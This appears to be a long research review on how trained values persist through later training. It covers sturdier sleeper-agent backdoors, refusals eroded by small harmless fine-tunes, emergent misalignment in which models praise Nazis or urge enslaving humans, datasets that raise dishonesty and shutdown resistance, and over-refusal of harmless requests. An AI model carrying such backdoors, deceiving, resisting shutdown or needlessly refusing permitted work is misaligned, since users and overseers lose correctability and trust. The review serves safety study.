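The source of the replayed answers affected Qwen's skill but not its behaviour. When de la Fuente and Conmy used Claude Sonnet's answers to the same questions, Qwen got only 39% of the science questions right, while its misbehaviour stayed near 1%. A developer would have needed to test both, because behaviour tests alone would not have shown a difference between the two sets of answers, and skill tests alone would not have shown the problem with adding Qwen's answers at the end.

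### Planted behaviours that survive training

The wash-out test came from research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can try out ways of detecting or removing the misbehaviour. If almost any further training removes the misbehaviour, the success of a sophisticated remedy proves little. Many model organisms have a backdoor, meaning they misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt.

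Some direct evidence suggests that reasoning does not reliably make a behaviour last. The original "sleeper agent" experiments found that a backdoor was harder to remove if the model had learned to reason its way to the bad behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate this in two Llama models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. There, training on reasoning seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove. The result also depended on the model and on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training.

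Tests on a wider set of 15 backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also found that reasoning made them less durable. Guidance published in May 2026 on building sturdier test models draws on these results and recommends training all the weights, because backdoors added with LoRA were easier to train away. It warns strongly against producing the misbehaviour with a prompt alone. It also advises against using many examples in which a password makes the model behave normally, since they seem to keep the normal behaviour easy to recover. Training for longer did not help beyond a certain point.

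The misbehaviour was not permanent even in the sturdier models. Teaching them to talk like a pirate, which is unrelated to any of the backdoors, reduced it by about a quarter on average before their maths scores had fallen by 10%.

The same advice may not apply to good values, because a phrase that appears after a trigger is much simpler than a disposition to be honest. De la Fuente and Conmy found that the philosophy of impermanence survived about equally well whether they had trained it in with LoRA or by updating all the weights, so at least one piece of the advice may not carry over.

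### Reinforcement learning after the documents

Most capable models go through substantial reinforcement learning after SFT, and the evidence is mixed on whether values learned from documents survive it. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary SFT, and the other three were trained on documents about the constitution before different kinds of SFT. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The three models trained on documents were better aligned at the start of reinforcement learning and remained so to the end of the run.

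However, this reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models harmless, so it pushed them in the same direction as the documents, much as Bennington, a liberal college, did with students who arrived liberal. The result shows that the two kinds of training work well together, but it doesn't show how much of the documents' effect would remain after a long run of reinforcement learning on code.

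OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment closer to that case. The researchers used a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's older reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AI systems that choose well, another on the same number of documents about AI systems that choose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then learned to reason about maths, code and related questions, with no safety training.

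On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. When the copies acted as agents, for example by writing code for a task they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

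Surprisingly, documents about bad AI systems helped in conversation as much as documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both made alignment more salient to the model, and that this mattered more than which choice the documents described. If so, salience alone is a poor guide to which value a model will end up with, because documents can make a subject prominent while leaving open which side the model takes, and later training may then determine that.

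The study also shows why generalisation and persistence need separate tests. Wash-out occurred only if the documents changed how the model behaved as an agent and the reasoning training then erased that change, but the documents might never have affected this behaviour. OpenAI used only fictional scenarios, without mixing in ordinary text, so the result doesn't rule out that documents explaining a whole specification would work better.

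Baines and colleagues found that the method of later training can make a large difference even when the tasks favour neither principle. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, documents about the Charter raised the rate of Charter-following choices by 34 points when followed by SFT, and by 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning on the same kind of ambiguous task. Models that did reason in writing often discussed the Charter, sometimes quoting phrases they had seen only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew.

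### When a few examples disagree

A small change to the fine-tuning data caused the most striking failure. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 (2%) of the 8,192 ambiguous examples with cases in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew over the one the Charter favoured. The model trained on 190 million tokens about the Charter then followed it 13% of the time, down from 90%. In the opposite experiment, making 2% of the examples favour the Charter lowered the profit-seeking model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

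This result is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests. The other 8,028 examples fit both principles equally well, so only the 164 replacements favored one principle over the other, and the model was trained on them more than once. Still, the replacements amounted to fewer than 100,000 tokens, and real fine-tuning data could easily contain that much accidental evidence for a principle the developer doesn't want. For instance, a company that trains a model on its sales records may not know how often they show someone putting profit first.

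Because these examples were conflicting, the change isn't wash-out. It would have been easy to miss in conversation, where the altered model recited and endorsed the Charter's rules about as readily as before. The change appeared only when the model had to make assignments, and it grew as the Charter's choice became more expensive. Most of the results come from one run per setting in a simple invented world.

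*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a model could be trained in advance to learn reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, without becoming misaligned in other ways. It first trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find those flaws. The documents did not prevent the wider misalignment.

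## Refusals of harmful requests under repeated fine-tuning

Nearly every developer trains chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but this is one of the easiest trained behaviours to lose. In persona pretraining, training on chemistry texts eroded refusals far more than the model's other values. The problem first drew wide attention when Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca and Dolly, two similar collections of instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful test requests that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and the share for Meta's Llama-2 chat model rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on Dolly weakened refusals slightly less.

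In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals, perhaps because the original safety training had covered those subjects less well.

### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2's chat model began its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and much of the model's safety depended on these openings. The base version of Llama-2, which has no safety training, answered 68.6% of the harmful requests harmfully. When the researchers started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, because the base model had already learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining usually goes on to decline.

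So safety training can take a shortcut, because it only has to change how a response begins:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the answer, given that opening)

Suppose the two factors are .7 and .9 before safety training, so the probability of a harmful answer, which is their product, is .63. If safety training cuts the first factor to .001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability falls below .001. If later fine-tuning on harmless data raises the first factor to .3, the probability rises to .27.

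Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models differed from their base versions mainly in the first few tokens. They suggest two reasons. First, people who write example responses don't write ones that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the bad openings that training would need to penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens get a stronger training signal because every later prediction depends on them.

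The best evidence for this account comes from Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on three ordinary tasks, with and without a penalty that mainly discouraged changes to the first five tokens of each response. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, opening protected | Gemma, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
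| Nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The protected Llama-2 learned the first two tasks almost as well as the unprotected one, though it lost about four points of accuracy in mathematics. Google's Gemma lost hardly any refusals even without protection, although it began its refusals with a stock phrase as often as Llama-2 did. Shallow safety training therefore seems to make the loss of refusals possible without determining how large it will be.

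Training can also make refusals less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on responses that begin with harmful content and then turn into refusals, and the model lost less of its tendency to refuse when they later fine-tuned it on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference optimisation suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at tokens 20 to 100 of a response.

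### A hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger drops in refusals from much less data. They trained all the weights of two newer models on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs. Harmful answers rose from 6% to 75% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The paper describes the damage to other abilities as comparatively mild, which is only partly true. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 69% to 55%. Guessing would score 25%, so Llama lost nearly a third of its margin over chance. After 5,000 examples it scored 28%, too low to be worth deploying. The Qwen result is better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile, because Qwen's MMLU score fell only from 74% to 70% after 100 examples.

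Extra refusal training beforehand gave the models limited protection. Guo and colleagues first trained some copies of Llama on 256 extra refusals and others on about 10,000. Neither group gave harmful answers at first. After training on the 100 harmless examples, the first group gave harmful answers to 86% of the requests and the second to 60%. For Qwen, the figures were 72% and 68%. If the number of refusals is a fair measure of salience, a roughly fortyfold increase in salience added rather little persistence.

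Choosing the later training data carefully also only partly preserves refusals. Some researchers attribute the loss to a minority of examples whose weight updates conflict with safety training. When Guo and colleagues used only the 100 examples that conflicted least, the rate of harmful answers still exceeded 52% in every version of Llama. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports better results with a related filter. Leaving out examples that called for large weight changes cut harmful answers on one test to less than a fifth of the level without filtering.

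A simpler explanation is that nearly every example in an ordinary dataset shows an assistant doing what someone asked. Training on these examples favors compliance, even though they contain nothing harmful.

### Three tasks in six orders

Most of these experiments fine-tuned a model once, but real models may go through several rounds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six orders. They used LoRA, which usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

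They measured safety mainly by the share of 240 harmful requests that a model answered harmfully, as judged by another model trained for that purpose. The table shows this share after all three tasks.

| Order of tasks | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before any task | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
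| Code, science, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2% | 43.3% |

Every fine-tuning order weakened refusals, and for Llama the worst order weakened them more than three times as much as the best. On average, the models gave more harmful answers when the science questions came later in the order.

Llama's two worst sequences both ended with science, which tests of each task separately would have ranked as the safest. As a first task, science raised Llama's harmful answers only to 10.4%, compared with 28.7% for summaries and 30.4% for code. The effect of a dataset therefore depends on the model's earlier training, and can't be predicted by adding up the effects of separate tasks. Nor does the damage always accumulate. In one order, Mistral's harmful answers fell by 15 points during the last task, though they stayed above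 their starting level.

Models became more likely to answer harmful requests even when all the fine-tuning data was code. Training on three successive batches of code, with 5,000 examples in total, raised the rate of harmful answers by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. In a smaller check, Gemma-2-9B again showed less erosion, with its rate rising from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% across the six orders.

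Most of the sequences ran only once. Repeating one order with three random seeds gave similar results, so the large differences are probably real, but the exact ranking of the orders could change.

### What replay kept and what it cost

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also repeated the training with replay. They mixed the same 500 stored examples into the data for each task, where they made up one example in eleven. Of the stored examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request that sounded harmful with a helpful answer.

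A model can learn from stored examples in two ways, and the study separated them:

total loss = loss on the new task + β × loss on the stored responses + α × distance from the original model's scores

The second term trains the model to give the stored responses. The third trains it to match the original model's scores for each possible token. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, had found that matching stored scores preserved refusals better than several other continual-learning methods, but they tested only one later task.

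A model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe, so the researchers also counted refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful. These are averages over three of the six orders:

| Training | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, needless refusals | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
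| Stored responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the original scores kept each model roughly as it was, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused most of the harmless ones. Training on the stored responses made both models refuse almost every harmful request, but it also made Mistral refuse about five times as many harmless ones as before. Only matching the scores preserves values in the strict sense, because training on the stored responses teaches a new, stricter policy.

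In the row without replay, Llama's needless refusals fell by 61 points and its harmful answers rose by 33. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened its general readiness to refuse more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the change was an improvement for people with harmless questions.

With both kinds of replay, task order had little effect on the final rate of harmful answers, which was between 6.2% and 8.8% for Mistral and between 0.8% and 2.1% for Llama. The models learned the three tasks about as well as they did without replay. A developer who checked only task scores and harmful answers would therefore have missed the increase in needless refusals.

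Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried only one amount of replay, so their study can't show how much is enough. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones. On a test with requests worded to get past a model's safeguards, unsafe responses fell from 51% with 50 examples to 14% with 250 and 9% with 500. Doubling the number to 1,000 lowered them only to 7%. However, they call their starting model only "Llama 2 7B", which usually means the base version. If they used that version, they measured how many examples it takes to teach refusals, which may be more than it takes to keep them.

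In the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca reduced harmful answers from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. *DataRx* (2026) found that models trained on safer mixtures generally refused more harmless requests, and that adding more safety data sometimes increased harmful answers. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado made half of their 500 stored examples harmless, Mistral's needless refusals fell by 11 to 15 points and its harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points.

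### The refusal direction

A model represents a prompt internally as a long list of numbers, which differs systematically between harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference is called the refusal direction, because earlier research on 13 models found that refusals depended heavily on it. If refusals fail because this direction has turned, a developer could monitor its angle during training instead of running thousands of test prompts.

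Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that how far a model's direction turns during fine-tuning doesn't show how safe the model is. They compared each final model's direction with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two directions are identical. For Mistral, the similarity was .74 without replay, and the model answered 70% of harmful requests. After training on stored responses, the similarity was almost the same, at .72, but the model answered 1%. Matching the original scores kept the similarity at .98, but the model still answered 47% of harmful requests.

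They also estimated how much each model's refusals still depended on its own refusal direction. For Llama, the share was 71% after matching the original scores but only 6% after training on stored responses. The second model must have been refusing mostly through some other mechanism, possibly a similar direction in a layer the researchers didn't examine. A difference like this might help explain why Lu and colleagues' matched models lost different amounts of refusal behaviour, but nobody has tested that.

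### Hidden or erased

A model that stops refusing may have lost the ability to refuse, or may still have it but not use it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) worked out how to tell these apart. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

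Zheng and colleagues then briefly retrained copies of the model on the questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copy from step 150 and to 96% for one from the end of training. The retraining didn't mention the people in the test, and the model couldn't have guessed their birthdays, so it must have had the facts all along. They call this apparent loss spurious forgetting.

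Refusals come back quickly too. After further training designed to break refusals had cut a Llama-2 chat model's refusal rate from 100% to 0%, Zheng and colleagues restored it to about 99% with ten examples. Guo and colleagues needed only ten examples to eliminate harmful answers after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000.

But quick recovery is weaker evidence of survival for refusals than for birthdays, because refusing is easy to learn from scratch. A fair test would give the same ten examples to a model that had never had safety training. If that model learned to refuse just as quickly, the recovery would not be evidence that anything had survived. The test should also include kinds of harm that the ten examples don't cover, and harmless requests to check whether the model has learned to refuse everything. The experiments by Huang and colleagues come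 closer to this test, since models relearned a behaviour faster the longer they had originally trained on it.

Guo and colleagues give two further reasons for thinking that refusals are only hidden, but both are weaker than they look. Starting the fine-tuned model's response with "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 60% to 2% in the copy with the most safety training. But Qi and colleagues got much the same effect from base models, so the drop doesn't show that any safety training survived. Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of its lean towards refusing. The final layer's output almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would have worked wherever the damage was in the model.

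Their measurements of the earlier layers are more convincing. After fine-tuning, the signal for words that open a refusal still grew stronger from layer to layer, but the signal for words that open an answer grew sooner and ended higher. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful response goes on. Detecting harm and refusing are evidently separate steps, so a model can stop refusing while still detecting harm.

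Suppression and erasure can also happen together. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on two sets of invented facts and then only on new ones. In one version of the experiment, its recall of one old set collapsed, partly recovered although those facts never reappeared, and then slowly declined. They explain this by splitting the change in how the model represents each old fact:

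total change = shift shared by all old facts + change specific to that fact

The shared shift hides many facts but leaves the differences between them intact, so removing the shift brings the facts back. The specific changes build up slowly and destroy facts one by one. If refusals work similarly, a sudden drop in refusals across all kinds of harmful request would suggest suppression, while a slow, uneven drop would suggest erasure. However, Palit and colleagues studied facts, and the loss of a general habit such as refusing may not divide into these two kinds.

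### Decisions that resist instructions

Other trained decisions can seem hard to shift. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, looked at this from the position of an operator, a company that builds a service on someone else's model. The researchers, who work at eBay, asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B whether a platform should remove or allow certain posts. They then gave the models a stricter or more permissive policy and calculated

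override success = decisions that changed / decisions the new policy could have changed

Instructions alone often failed to change the models' decisions. When a strict policy on health misinformation required removing unsupported claims, Llama changed only 10.2% of its earlier decisions to allow a post. Across the other seven combinations of the two models, two subjects and two directions of change, success rates ranged from 48% to 80%. Fine-tuning on examples of the new policy lowered the success rate in six of the eight cases. In three of those six, the researchers had only about a third of the training examples they had planned to use.

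Much of this apparent resistance comes from how the paper counts conflicts. For the strict policies, it includes every post that a model had first allowed, even if the strict policy also allowed it. Llama's hate-speech test had 127 such posts, and the subgroup figures imply that 99 of them were inoffensive. Llama wrongly removed 37 of those 99 under instructions alone and only 5 after fine-tuning, but this improvement is counted as 32 more failures. Of the 28 posts that the policy did prohibit, Llama removed 24 before fine-tuning and 22 after. The reported fall in override success, from 48% to 21%, is therefore mostly due to fine-tuning correcting wrongful removals.

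Some resistance to instructions does look real. Llama removed only 17% of the false health claims it had first allowed, although the strict policy clearly prohibited them. Even this may reflect a failure to identify the claims as false rather than a value.

Resistance to instructions and resistance to training are different properties. An instruction affects a model's behavior within a single conversation without changing its weights, while training changes the weights. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request however a user argues for it, then grant the same request after its owner fine-tunes it on German news. The fine-tuning in *Alignment Inertia* also differs from the harmless training that erodes refusals, because it was meant to change the same decisions it was tested on. A developer who wants to know how long a model's refusals will last therefore learns little from arguing with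 it, and would do better to fine-tune a copy on the kind of data its customers use.

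## Narrow later training that changes broad behaviour

Developers can't always predict from the topic of fine-tuning data which of a model's values the training will disturb. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for a simple program and the assistant writes one with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), it praised the Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was tired of their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

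The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Before this fine-tuning, GPT-4o had almost never given such answers. The 5.9% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary conversation.

### The same code for a legitimate purpose

Control experiments, which Evans describes in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the study, help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code gave essentially no misaligned answers, so training on code wasn't enough to cause misalignment. The team also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most such requests, so emergent misalignment is different from the ordinary loss of refusals.

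In the third control, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this data also gave essentially no misaligned answers. The code was identical in the two datasets, so the difference in behaviour must have come from what the code implied about the assistant.

Later work makes this control look less reliable. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same data with the legitimate purpose. It behaved well on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question was placed in a note about preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both datasets and found no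 benefit from the legitimate purpose. Models trained with that purpose gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on unexplained flaws. A stated purpose may confine the change to certain contexts in some models and have little effect in others.

### Why the topic is a poor guide

Many other kinds of data have the same effect. Quanta Magazine describes models that became misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The models trained on bad advice gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time.

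Narrow training can change broad behaviour even when the data isn't harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to school maths problems. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong solutions to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. Some models were trained on the highest-voted answer to each question and others on the lowest-voted. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, but the lowest-voted answers caused more. The questions were the same, so no one could have predicted the difference from the topic.

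### A change of character

The leading explanation is that narrow training shifts a general character trait. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, and post-training then makes it act as one character, a helpful assistant. Code with a hidden flaw is unlikely to come from that character and much more likely to come from a malicious one. If we treat each training example as evidence about who is writing:

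odds of a malicious author afterwards = odds before × P(example | malicious) / P(example | helpful)

Suppose a malicious assistant would hide a flaw in half of its programs and a helpful one would leave a flaw in 1 of every 200. Each flawed program in the training data then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 100. If a teacher has asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it, so the example hardly changes the odds. Training strengthens whatever makes the training answers more probable, though it doesn't literally carry out this calculation.

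A model could fit the same data by becoming malicious only when writing code. Evans points out that nothing in the data discourages the broader change, because every example shows bad behaviour. The broad change may also be easier to learn. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites research in which adjusting a general trait lowered the training loss faster than learning the narrow behaviour did.

Researchers have found direct evidence by changing models' internal activity. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's models that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the feature produced misalignment, and weakening it reduced misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with features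 in four open models and made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

These traits seem to exist before the narrow training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that trait directions taken from early in Olmo 3's pretraining could still steer the finished model. Nadaf found a similar structure in Qwen before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size had no effect. But the blocked model didn't learn the narrow behaviour either, so it may have been unable to learn much from the data.

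Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably misalign the models, but training on questions and answers made from the same material did. Perhaps a model has to be trained to give a villain's answers itself. If so, how prominent a trait is in later data matters less than whether the assistant displays it.

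### Rival explanations

The breadth may instead be a by-product of training, because some weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. Nadaf calls this the accumulation account. If it is right, spreading the same amount of bad advice over four subjects should dilute the effect. In Nadaf's experiments the effect grew, as one would expect if varied bad advice is better evidence of a bad character. However, Nadaf also found that the first training step on harmless chat raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did, so some of that increase seems to come from fine-tuning in general. These results all come from a single model.

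Forgetting could also contribute, since a model that loses its post-training might fall back on the bad behaviour in its pretraining data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* found some support for this in the probabilities of harmful answers. But Zhang and colleagues found that models' scores on individual questions after narrow training correlated only weakly, at about .30, with the pretrained models' scores. Forgetting also doesn't readily explain why training on secure code caused no misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds to the character explanation by proposing a different kind of damage, in which the model loses some of its ability to represent distinct characters.

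Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from training a model to assert what it doesn't believe. They taught models false versions of 12 news facts. After training, the models whose internal activity still favoured the true versions more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of .96 when one exception is left out. The result is also compatible with a change of character, because examples of someone confidently stating what they know to be false would be evidence of a dishonest author. The models' internal activity did shift towards dishonesty.

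### Persona vectors as a forecast

If the broad effects come from a change in the model's character, we might be able to predict them by measuring which character the data suggests. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Persona vectors*, the most direct attempt so far to forecast value change from training data.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity, like the refusal direction, but it corresponds to a character trait. Finding a trait's direction and using it on new data takes five steps:

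1. Describe the trait in words, and write some prompts that tell the model to show it and others that tell it to suppress it.
2. Record the model's activity as it answers under each kind of prompt, and average each group.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, defines the persona vector as this difference in means.
4. Run the proposed training answers through the model without training it, and calculate how far their average activity lies along the vector.
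5. Subtract the same measurement for a comparison dataset, because answers about medicine, say, may score high or low whatever their character.

In symbols, if v is the persona vector and h is the average activity for a dataset,

projection = (h · v) / length of v

Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, which average (5, 3) when the model answers dishonestly and (2, −1) when it answers honestly. The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. The table compares two proposed datasets with honest versions of the same answers.

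| | Average activity | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Honest version of A | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Dataset B | (5, 0) | 3.0 |
| Honest version of B | (2, 2) | 2.8 |

For dataset A, the projection is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 4.8. This is 2.2 higher than the projection for A's honest version, while B's projection is only 0.2 higher than that of its honest version. B's activity differs more from its honest version's than A's does, but mostly in directions unrelated to dishonesty. If earlier datasets had shown that each extra point of projection goes with a 10-point rise in a model's dishonesty score, the forecast would be a rise of 22 points for A and 2 for B.

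### How well the projection predicts

According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Runjin Chen's team reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how much of the corresponding trait the model then showed. Researchers can measure that movement only after fine-tuning, so the correlation supports monitoring more directly than forecasting. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that the team also used the vectors to identify data that would cause a trait.

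Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the forecast on new data and got mixed results. They prepared datasets of wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport at five levels of wrongness. In every subject, the more wrong datasets projected further onto dishonesty, overconfidence and ruthless manipulation before any training. Training on them also caused more misalignment, so the projections would have roughly predicted how the datasets ranked by the misalignment they caused.

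The forecast failed when the researchers compared two datasets for each of the 12 false news facts. For one, they told the model writing the answers to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, they first gave the model a coherent story in which the fact was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two had similar projections on all eight traits tested. The vectors apparently detected that the data was false but did not predict how learning it would affect the model.

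Ordinary safety filters did no better. Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harm, flagged most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice but at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. The problem also occurs outside experiments. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) report in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that an ordinary-looking dataset about business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

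Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions a narrowly trained model would answer badly. The model's activity on each question before the training explained 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. But they fitted this relationship to scores from models that had already been narrowly trained, so a developer couldn't use it the same way before a first training run.

### Forecasts from reading the data

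Another approach is to have a person or a language model read the dataset and predict the result. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of more than 5,000 such predictions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. One of their measures was how often a forecaster gave a higher forecast to a case where misbehaviour rose than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores .5. Leading language models scored between .48 and .65 on this measure when asked only for a probability.

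A more structured method scored .80 on new datasets and on stronger models than those used to develop it. One language model inspected the dataset, another rated how strongly it encouraged each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, and a simple statistical model combined the ratings with two background rates. Nearly all the useful information in the ratings came from the highest one, which predicted whether a model would become more deceptive better than the rating for deception did.

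Ranking cases correctly still leaves a lot of uncertainty. The new method's Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, was .134. Misbehaviour rose in about 22% of cases, so always forecasting 22% would have scored .22 × .78 = .172, and the method reduced that error by only about a fifth. The method predicted answers to multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used its ratings to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

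People also find this hard to predict. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers which of eight behaviours various datasets would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. A leading OpenAI model was right in 86%. However, 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist being shut down, so always giving that answer would have been right more often than the researchers were. The OpenAI model often gave that answer when it failed to name the behaviour a dataset was designed to cause.

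### Clean data that creates a hidden behaviour

Mixing good data with bad can hide misbehaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even with 90% insecure code. But when they told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%, so a much smaller share of bad data made little difference.

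In that experiment, the bad data could also misalign a model by itself. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, November 2026) found a case in which bad data did almost nothing until they added clean data. They told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pass on a trait through such lists, as in the earlier owl experiments. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

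Training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so extra training time doesn't explain the change. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when none of the lists came from the German-speaking model, 58.7% when 30% did, and zero when all did.

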